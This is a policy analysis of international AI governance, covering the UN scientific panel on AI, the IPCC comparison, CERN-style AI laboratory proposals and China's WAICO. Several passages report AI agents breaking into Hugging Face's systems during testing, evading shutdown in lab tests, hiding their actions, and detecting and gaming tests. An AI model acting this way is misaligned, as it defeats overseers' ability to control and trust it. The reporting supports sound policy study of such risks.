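The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. The Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026 to three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Each year they must summarise the research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without recommending policies, and present the summary at the UN's Global Dialogue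 on AI Governance. They can also publish shorter "thematic briefs" whenever they see a need.

The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The panel still includes Americans, but the American vote suggests that Washington will feel little obligation to use the panel's findings.

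The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI. This probably made it easier for countries to agree on the panel, but it means the panel won't provide shared evidence about much of what the United States and China fear from each other, such as AI-controlled drones.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

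Its first thematic brief followed in September. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson of the break-in was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable.

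### What Chinese and American experts agreed on

The July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) includes a warning useful to both governments: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The panel adds that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

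The report's 40 authors include Haitao Song and Jian Wang from China and Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer from the United States. The panel calls the content a "broad consensus" and does not expect every member to endorse every point, so these four may not all agree with every word of the warning. But the warning appears in the executive summary, where a member who strongly disagreed would have had good reason to object.

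Chinese and American scientists have issued joint warnings before, at the unofficial International Dialogues on AI Safety. The panel's warning has more official standing because the General Assembly appointed the people who wrote it. Chinese and American officials can cite it without relying on an American company or the Chinese state. China's state news agency, Xinhua, also reported the panel's concerns in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), which quotes Bengio's statement that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

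### The climate panel as a model

People often compare both AI assessments with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate science for governments since 1990. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for judging the evidence. Once a government has approved a summary, it will find it harder to dispute the findings. But governments can also delay the text, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

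| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in the text | Their nominees comment, but the writers decide | None | They review drafts and approve the summary |
| Time between main reports | About one year | One year | Six to seven years |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable AI | All non-military effects of AI | Climate change |

The details about the IPCC come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke says the bloc wanted governments to give the AI panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and the panel ended up more independent of governments than the IPCC.

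The panel's independence from companies is less certain. Governments broadly agreed that technology companies should not influence it, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Excluding them would have deprived the panel of experts who know how companies build advanced models. But they may find it awkward to criticise their employers, and the panel's founding resolution set no detailed rules on conflicts of interest.

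The International AI Safety Report depends more on a single government than the UN panel does. Britain commissioned the report and provides much of its staff, so a change in British policy could end it. The British institute that works on the report also ran the Alignment Project, which closed after one round of grants. The panel is a standing UN body with several donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy.

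Both AI assessments are produced much faster than the IPCC's. The UN panel wrote its first report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. This left little time for checking, and some weak evidence got into the report. For example, the panel reports that an AI health assistant in a national health app diagnosed patients with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a foreign rival. It does not name the product, but it cites a trade magazine article about an assistant from Sber, a Russian company. The report's employment figures are also slightly inconsistent. In the executive summary, over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while in a later chapter, roughly 60 percent of American employment is in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Neither problem affects the warning about AI agents, but a longer review might have caught both.

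The UN panel has the wider political reach. It reports to a meeting of all UN members, and its executive summary is available in all six official UN languages. Two days after the brief on the Hugging Face incident appeared, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat", which is much stronger than the panel's own cautious wording. A well-known co-chair like Bengio can get world leaders' attention as a written report rarely does, but governments that dislike the message could use such speeches to question the panel's neutrality.

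Neither assessment has much formal support from the United States, which is a problem because the country has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. China supports both, having nominated an expert for the International AI Safety Report and voted for the UN panel.

### Where the comparison with climate science fails

An assessment of climate science can stay useful for years because the main findings change slowly. Findings about AI become outdated much faster. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, a seven-year IPCC cycle of 84 months would allow for 12 doublings:

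84 months ÷ 7 months per doubling = 12 doublings, and 2¹² = 4,096

If the trend lasts for the seven years until the next report, AI could by then complete tasks about 4,000 times as long as before. Nobody knows whether it will last that long, but even in one year, task length would grow three to eight times. According to the AI Safety Report, in early 2025 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person just under 10 minutes, and a year later they could complete some that take about half an hour.

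The evidence on loss of control changed even faster. In July the UN panel illustrated its warning about disobedient AI with laboratory tests. By September it was analysing an incident that had affected another company's systems. An annual report would have been months late, so the thematic briefs may be more useful than the main reports. But the briefs get less scientific scrutiny, and the panel released the September one before editing was complete.

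Companies also control much of the evidence. Climate scientists can measure temperatures and carbon dioxide themselves, but private companies produced 91 percent of the notable AI models released in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and that developers design most of the safety tests. For its case study of AI hacking, the panel relied largely on accounts by Anthropic, which built the model, and Mozilla, which used it to find flaws in the Firefox browser. The case study describes no independent test of the model.

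An assessment that uses only published evidence is easy to join, but its experts cannot see what companies don't publish. Joint testing by government institutes could fill some of this gap. However, the international network has so far published tests mainly of open-weight models.

Unlike the atmosphere, AI models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before a model's release. If so, the experts would have some misleading evidence even with complete access to a company's test results.

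### Whether the reports change policy or research

There is little direct evidence that either assessment has changed a law or a research budget. The AI Safety Report informed discussions at the 2026 summit in India. At a session there, one speaker described it as an attempt to provide a "ground truth" and called for stronger political will to act on it, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. That suggests governments were reading the findings more than acting on them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly told governments "do not wait" when the UN panel's report came out (UN News, 2026).

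Some safety practices improved between the two editions of the AI Safety Report. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced models, and a few governments began to require such practices by law. But the report does not claim credit for these changes, and the companies had reasons of their own, including pressure from customers and regulators. There is also no sign that an international assessment influenced one of the most forceful government actions of 2026, the American ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models.

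The effect on research is also hard to see so far. The UN panel lists questions it cannot yet answer confidently, such as how much AI increases the risk of a deliberately created pandemic and whether existing AI rules work in practice. An international fund could use this list to choose projects, but the panel published it only in July, and most research grants take longer than that to arrange.

The clearest influence so far is that of the AI Safety Report on the UN panel, which cites it on several central points, including what both call the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose ineffective rules, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late. Bengio and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also contributed to the AI Safety Report. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two assessments as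 independent confirmation.

Both assessments are supposed to summarise existing research, so a specialist at the British or American testing institute will find little new in them. They are more useful to governments without such specialists, which is most governments. The UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and adds that even many rich countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Without these assessments, an official in one of these countries would have to choose between the claims of competing companies. A summary can help the official decide which claims to question, though the country would still need training and computing power to test a model itself.

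A more serious criticism is that experts may agree on wording by leaving out something important. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI describes systems that perceive, learn and act, but not the people who build and train them. Governments might copy that definition into laws that then fail to hold developers responsible. The risk is real because such definitions do get reused, and the panel's own reflects earlier wording from the OECD and the EU. But a government that reads beyond the definition will find much about human responsibility. The panel traces most harm to decisions about how to design and use AI, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and it writes that private companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

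The September brief applied existing research to an incident that was only weeks or months old, and separated what the incident had shown from what more capable agents might do later. Without the brief, governments would have relied more on explanations from OpenAI and Hugging Face, both of which had reputations to protect.

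## Proposals for a shared AI laboratory modelled on CERN

An international assessment can only summarise existing research. Some scientists and politicians want governments to do research together in a shared laboratory, usually modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has proposed pooling Europe's AI resources in a similar way.

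### How CERN and ITER work

After the Second World War, no European country could afford to compete alone with American and Soviet physics. European governments therefore shared the cost of CERN under a binding treaty, as Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* recounts. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* traces the proposal for a multinational laboratory to a 1949 conference in Lausanne. The treaty took effect in 1954.

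CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN spends most of the money on machines that no university could build, especially the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator. It employs about 2,500 people, but more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its machines while keeping their jobs at home. Its treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Non-members can also take part, and CERN lists the United States, Japan and Canada among its close partners.

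ITER, the fusion project, is a better precedent than CERN for cooperation between rivals. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed its founding agreement in 2006, and all seven are still members. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. ITER's members mostly contribute parts, which they make in their own factories and ship to the site in southern France. Each country's industry learns to make difficult components, but a late or faulty part from one country can hold up all the others. In 2006, the members expected ITER to start operating in about 2016. They later moved the date to 2025, and now expect it to be 2034. They have tolerated the delays partly because nobody is selling fusion power yet, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

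People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different projects. *CERN for AI*, a debate announcement from the Geneva security institute GCSP, asks whether such a body should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic safety research. It also asks whether the body should be a central facility, a network or a fund. The main proposals are for a European laboratory to catch up with American companies, a joint centre for safety research, and a single international project to replace the race between countries.

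### A European laboratory to catch up

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has planned a European laboratory in two reports. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) estimates its cost, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes its institutional design. The founding members would be the EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, and Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join at a lower level, without votes or access to sensitive work.

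Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the governing board, and their votes would depend partly on how much each country pays. They would appoint the director and take major decisions by a large majority, but would not be involved in daily management. Companies could advise the board but not vote. Two panels of independent experts would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and releasing its models safely.

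Petropoulos and colleagues model the laboratory's research structure on ARPA, the American defence agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would get five to seven years, a large budget and the freedom to choose their partners. Ordinary programmes would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe. Research with military or criminal uses, such as work on cyberattacks, would stay inside a secure central site.

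The laboratory would release its models openly at first, then add restrictions as models became more dangerous. If a model was too risky for open release, the laboratory would license its weights to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them.

Juijn and colleagues advise Europe to spread the money over three to ten neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, such as systems with mathematical limits on their behaviour, rather than copy the American companies' methods. Europe would be betting that at least one of these approaches works. The companies have more experience and better equipment, so a laboratory that merely repeated their work would probably stay behind them.

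Other plans would include more countries. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls on mid-sized powers to pool their computing, researchers and data to build competitive frontier models. Public AI (2025) promotes an international public-private laboratory modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries created together to compete with American manufacturers.

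### A joint centre for safety research

A safety centre would study how to test and control AI without trying to build the most capable model. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that no single global institution coordinates research on safer AI. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* concludes that an international body would be better suited to studying AI risks than a national one. Researchers at CIGI, a Canadian think tank, have examined how to design a joint laboratory for safety and security, according to PYMNTS. Earlier, Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed a multilateral institute for AI research in general, based at an established university and with its own laboratory.

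Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that suits both companies and governments. The criticism applies especially to proposals for a safety-focused laboratory, whose supporters have said more about its purpose than its budget.

In an invented example, Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and the EU set up a centre with 300 staff and a budget of €300 million a year. Each member has one vote, as at CERN, and an independent director chooses the projects. The centre publishes its results unless a small panel finds that they would help someone cause serious harm. Visiting researchers from any country, including China, can work on open projects but cannot use unreleased models.

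If each employee costs €500,000 a year, as Juijn and colleagues assume for their laboratory, salaries take half the money and computing takes the rest. This would be a large organisation for the field. Resolution, by comparison, plans to employ 40 to 80 people.

### A single project to replace national races

The most ambitious plans would bring all work on the most powerful models into one project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do almost all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposed project is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have a say in only a few important decisions.

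The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of AI chips. China could join later. Members would promise not to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project without the project's approval.

The plan gives no staff numbers because the project would hire one or more existing AI companies. It also gives no total budget, but the project would pay for training runs 3 to 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

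Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut them down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The members would decide case by case whether to publish a model's weights.

The United States would own 52 percent of the shares, the other founders together 15 percent, and cooperating countries 10 percent. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would depend on shares, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the principles it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block such a decision.

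However, this protection has a gap. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only shares with votes, the American share would be:

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 percent

That is just over two-thirds, so only the founders' separate consent would restrain the United States, and the draft treaty omits that condition. Better drafting could fix this, but the example shows how much the smaller members would depend on the exact wording.

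Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot project, absorb other frontier projects as it grew, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or company.

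### What the budgets would buy

Of these proposals, only the one for a European laboratory has a full budget. Juijn and colleagues based that budget on 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, housed at no more than five sites.

| European laboratory | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion |
| Connections between them | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
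| 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion |
| Other running costs | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

The laboratory would cost €10.5 billion a year, several times as much as CERN, but Petropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The Singapore Consensus group forecasts that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, which implies over $400 billion worldwide. The laboratory's yearly budget would be at most about 3 percent of that.

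A single data centre can also cost more than the whole laboratory. The European plan needs €24.5 billion of equipment and buildings for 470 megawatts of computing, or about €52 million per megawatt. American companies are now building sites of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more. At the same price per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site would cost about €52 billion.

The laboratory could still train a powerful model. Suppose each superchip can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. In 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, the whole system could do:

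200,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁷ calculations

By Belfield's figures, the laboratory could do about 50 times as many calculations in a month as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. But Belfield also thinks that one training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by 2030, 200 times as many as the laboratory could do in that month. The laboratory would also have to divide its computers among several research programmes. It could test new ideas at a scale far beyond any university, but it could not match the biggest companies for long.

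The European and international proposals conflict. After about a month of training at full capacity, the European laboratory would reach the limit of 10²⁷ calculations set by Forethought's proposed treaty. Germany and the Netherlands, which would be founding members of both projects, would then need the international project's permission to continue training.

The hypothetical safety centre would have €450 million for computing over three years. At Juijn and colleagues' prices, that would buy and house about 3,700 superchips, not counting electricity. In a month, these chips could do roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. Researchers could train a fairly large model from scratch, give it a hidden goal and test whether another team could detect it. They could also study open-weight models in detail. They could not build a frontier model, so they would need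 a company's permission to study one.

### What Europe has built

The EU's closest attempt so far is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes it as a virtual institute and a planned "CERN for AI". It links existing laboratories and has no central building. The European Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to its *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025).

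That is about one three-hundredth of the European laboratory's proposed budget. Most of the plans are for using AI in other sciences. The core of RAISE is a series of grant competitions, including one of €30 million for models in fields such as materials science and climate change, according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*. The Slovenian government's *AI in Science RAISE 2026* contains the text of a call that would create a trial network of materials science laboratories. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* lists a €17 million competition for "Science for AI", the part of RAISE about AI itself.

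At the end of August 2026, RAISE was still a pilot and seeking scientists for its advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). Some researchers want something much closer to the original CERN. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single centre with long-term public funding and warn against diluting the idea.

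Europe has gone further in sharing computers. Its EuroHPC partnership buys supercomputers that researchers and companies in member countries can use. In 2024 its eight machines had about 32,000 AI chips, mostly of an older type, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million. The EU has since begun setting up "AI Factories" around EuroHPC machines, but it capped computing investment at €400 million per site, enough for about 5,000 superchips.

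Larger sites may follow. In February 2025 von der Leyen promised €20 billion of EU money for an AI investment partnership but gave few details, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). Another €600 million from Horizon Europe should give scientists access to planned "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres), according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*.

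Countries outside the EU can take part by joining its research programmes. Britain joined EuroHPC, and Canada agreed to pay €99.3 million to join Horizon Europe. The United States and China have not joined Horizon Europe, so their researchers usually have to bring their own money. Individual competitions can also exclude certain countries for security reasons.

CERN itself has turned to a private company for help with AI. In October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI developer, to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. They disclosed no budget (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). CERN has the data and physicists that Mistral lacks, and Mistral knows how to train large models. A safety centre could make similar agreements with AI companies, but it would have less to offer them.

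### Objections and replies

Physicists travel to CERN because the Large Hadron Collider is the only machine of its kind, whereas AI researchers can rent chips from many companies. Kimmo Koski, who runs a Finnish computing centre, told Research Professional News that the EU should make better use of EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel". Juijn and colleagues reply that training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, so Europe can't simply combine computers in different countries. That is a good reason to build a few large sites, but EuroHPC or a company could build them. AI computers also wear out faster than the collider, which started up in 2008 and is still CERN's main machine. Petropoulos and colleagues put the chips' average life at four years.

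AI also has far more commercial and military value than particle physics. CERN can publish everything because the discovery of the Higgs boson gave no member an advantage in trade or war. A better way to train AI could give an advantage in both, so governments that worry about relative gains would withhold their best ideas. Companies would also compete for the laboratory's staff, and some offer top researchers millions of dollars in shares. A safety centre could avoid part of this problem by choosing subjects with little commercial value, but a laboratory that builds frontier models could not.

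International bodies often make decisions slowly. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new laboratory would stay two or three generations of models behind the companies unless those companies paused. Petropoulos and colleagues propose using an EU legal form called a Joint Undertaking to avoid the years that a new treaty takes. EuroHPC, which has this form, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But starting quickly did not ensure that it could recruit enough staff. In 2023 it hired only 21 of the extra people it needed, bringing its staff to 36, and blamed a shortage of both administrators and specialists.

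Theft is a greater danger for a laboratory with many members, because more people and governments have access to its work. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop even criminal groups or dishonest employees from stealing its models, let alone a foreign state. Admitting thousands of visitors, as CERN does, would be a serious risk for a laboratory with such models. The European plan would keep visitors out of its sensitive programmes. Forethought argues that a single project with no close competitor could protect its models more easily, although it admits that involving more countries could make security harder.

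A single project would also concentrate great power. If it succeeded, its members would control the world's only AGI, and other countries would have to rely on their promises. Forethought replies that the likely alternative is control by one government or a few companies, and that a group of democracies would insist on checks on each other. The technical safeguards it proposes are less reassuring. A government could seize the data centres on its territory and send engineers to disable the shutdown switches. Divided and encrypted weights would be harder to get around, but the same engineers could still train a new model.

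### Which version could work

The single project is the least likely of the three. The United States already has most of the world's AI computing power, so it has little reason to accept foreign limits. The Paris Peace Forum puts China's share at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. Forethought suggests that US partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, but concedes that such threats are very unlikely today. It thinks this could change if leaders believed that AGI was close. That possibility is a reason to prepare a plan, but negotiators writing a treaty in a crisis would have little time to find mistakes such as the one in the voting rules.

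The European laboratory makes more sense as insurance against losing access to foreign models than as a way to catch up. When the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, European users had no equivalent of their own. Even a European model a year behind would have been useful to hospitals or government offices that lost access. But Europe could get some of the same protection for much less than €10.5 billion a year by adapting open-weight models on its existing computers. The full laboratory is worth its cost only if its unusual research produces something the companies have missed.

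A safety centre withstands the objections best. It does not need the world's largest computer, can publish most of its work and costs about 3 percent as much as the European laboratory. Its main weakness is that its members would have to negotiate access to frontier models with American companies and probably with the American government. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* raises another doubt, that the world needs enforcement more than research, and a centre without legal powers would not change how companies behave. The centre could partly answer this by working first on verification mechanisms, since nobody can enforce a limit on AI training without a way to measure it. Verification is also one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest for rivals to share, so Chinese engineers could help design and test the instruments without seeing an unreleased model.

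## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and AI training for developing countries

Most plans for a shared laboratory come from rich countries and offer little to researchers in countries like Zambia or Laos. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, is aimed at developing countries. Its first priority is capacity building, which means helping these countries with training, computing power, data and institutions. By November 2026, 38 governments had signed its treaty, but China was still setting up the organization. Other programmes, some run by African researchers, have trained people for years.

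### From proposal to treaty

China proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 and planned from the start to base it in Shanghai, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, and the total reached 38 in August.

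Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviewed the treaty article by article. The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI and tasks it with matching countries that need AI with suppliers, helping with training, aligning national rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source software. None of these functions would let it inspect a company or penalise a member.

A Council of all the members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Sytnik (2026) explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that each country has one vote. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, a meeting needs at least 26, and 18 of those could adopt a decision. China has no veto, and if every member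 voted, it would need 12 others to block a proposal.

Members will pay yearly dues on the Universal Postal Union's scale, which has ten classes of countries and a special one for the least developed. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims. Neither condition limits how much one donor can give. A Chinese technology company could therefore fund much of the work, and the other members might find it hard to refuse the money.

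### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists WAICO's first 37 members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Vietnam. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's land and population. Based on current population figures, their share of the population is closer to 40 percent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

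No Western country has joined, and India's World, a foreign policy magazine, expects none to. Some members do have ties to the West, however. Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the European Union, and Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes that Britain coordinates. Many developing countries have not joined either. SESEC's list includes only 13 of Africa's 54 countries, and Nigeria and Egypt are not among them. According to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the Shanghai conference where the signing took place, so most of those represented did not sign.

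India is the most important developing country to stay out of the organization. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests that India did so because of security concerns and its other alignments, and warns that it could lose influence over AI rules that its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies help to write. In February 2026 India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on.

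Some governments may have to choose between working with the United States and working with China. According to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US government was drafting a letter in August to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Under a strict version of that policy, a country like Kenya could have to give up either the joint model tests or the Chinese training.

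### What operates so far

China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, and China's was the first. On 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China would keep working to get the organisation running and would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South, according to Xinhua.

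| Chinese offer | Part of WAICO? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Council and Secretariat in Shanghai | Yes | Leadership still unsettled in August 2026 |
| 5,000 AI training places over five years | A separate pledge by Xi Jinping | Announced July 2026 |
| AI application centres with ASEAN, the African Union and other groups | A separate pledge by Xi | Announced July 2026 |
| AI weather-warning system for 30 countries | A separate pledge by Xi | Announced July 2026 |
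| Visiting scholars from the global South at Fudan University | No | Launched July 2026 |
| Joint laboratories under the Belt and Road Initiative | No | More than 70 by 2025, in all sciences |

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports the training pledge, and *What Does Xi Jinping’s Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?* describes the centres and the weather system. The Fudan programme comes from CGTN's *World AI Conference*. The count of laboratories under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign investment and infrastructure, comes from Chinese officials cited in the Quincy Institute's *China’s Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation*. These laboratories, the oldest and largest item in the table, were set up without WAICO, and China could still deliver most of what it has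 promised if the organisation failed.

### What researchers in poorer countries lack

Computing power is the most obvious shortage. Countries outside the United States, China and the EU, including Japan, together have about 5 percent of the capacity in the largest AI clusters. Most research does not need a giant cluster, but it does need a few good chips. At the prices Juijn and colleagues used for their European laboratory, one superchip costs €65,000, roughly thirty times Kenya's yearly economic output per person. The UN Development Programme reported in 2024 that only 5 percent of Africa's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed, according to a survey by Zindi, an African platform for data science competitions.

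Data in local languages are also scarce. Africa has about 2,000 languages, and even the largest have little text online. Tens of millions of people speak Swahili, but the Swahili Wikipedia has only around 100,000 articles, compared with more than seven million in English. A language model trained on so little text makes more mistakes. It also tends to split words in these languages into more pieces, so a sentence takes more computing to process and costs the user more than the same sentence in English.

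Money alone cannot quickly fix the shortage of teachers. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 124 researchers per million people across all fields, compared with a world average of about 1,370, according to UNESCO's 2021 science report. A university that wants to start a doctoral programme in machine learning may have nobody to supervise the students, and the few qualified people can earn much more abroad.

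Graduates also need jobs that use their training, and a few companies provide them. InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunis in 2014, opened offices in several African cities before the German company BioNTech bought it in 2023 for up to £562 million. By then its head office was in London, closer to investors and customers.

These shortages make one another worse, so a scheme that addresses only one can achieve little. Trained researchers cannot run experiments without chips, and a new computing centre will sit idle or serve foreign customers if it has no trained staff.

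### Competing offers

Xi's 5,000 places work out at 1,000 a year. Spread evenly, that is seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the developing world's main bloc at the UN. That many doctorates a year could matter a good deal in a country as small as Lesotho, while the same number of places on a two-week course for officials would matter very little in Brazil. China has institutions that can offer longer training. The Quincy Institute describes an alliance of science organisations, linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that pays for scholarships and joint research in the global South. It also notes that political controls and strict data rules make foreign researchers hesitant to commit to China.

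The UN's plan is bigger but depends on donors. At the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund for AI capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. That is less than a tenth of the proposed budget for the European laboratory. Governments at the summit also took note of a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI resources. India's own programme is more concrete but was designed for Indians. It rents about 38,000 AI chips to local researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices.

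American policy has moved from aid towards sales. In September 2024 the State Department and eight American technology companies promised more than $100 million for computing access, training and local data. The Trump administration closed the main American aid agency in 2025 and that July set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) supports promoting exports because cheaper Chinese products that are "good enough" could otherwise become the default in much of the world. Such a package may suit a ministry that needs a working system, but it is less useful to a student who wants to learn how to build one.

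Britain and partners including Canada and the Gates Foundation announced £80 million for AI in Africa at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Part of the money was for research laboratories at African universities, which can employ people after they finish training. This addresses the shortage of jobs more directly than any of the other offers.

### The Deep Learning Indaba and Masakhane

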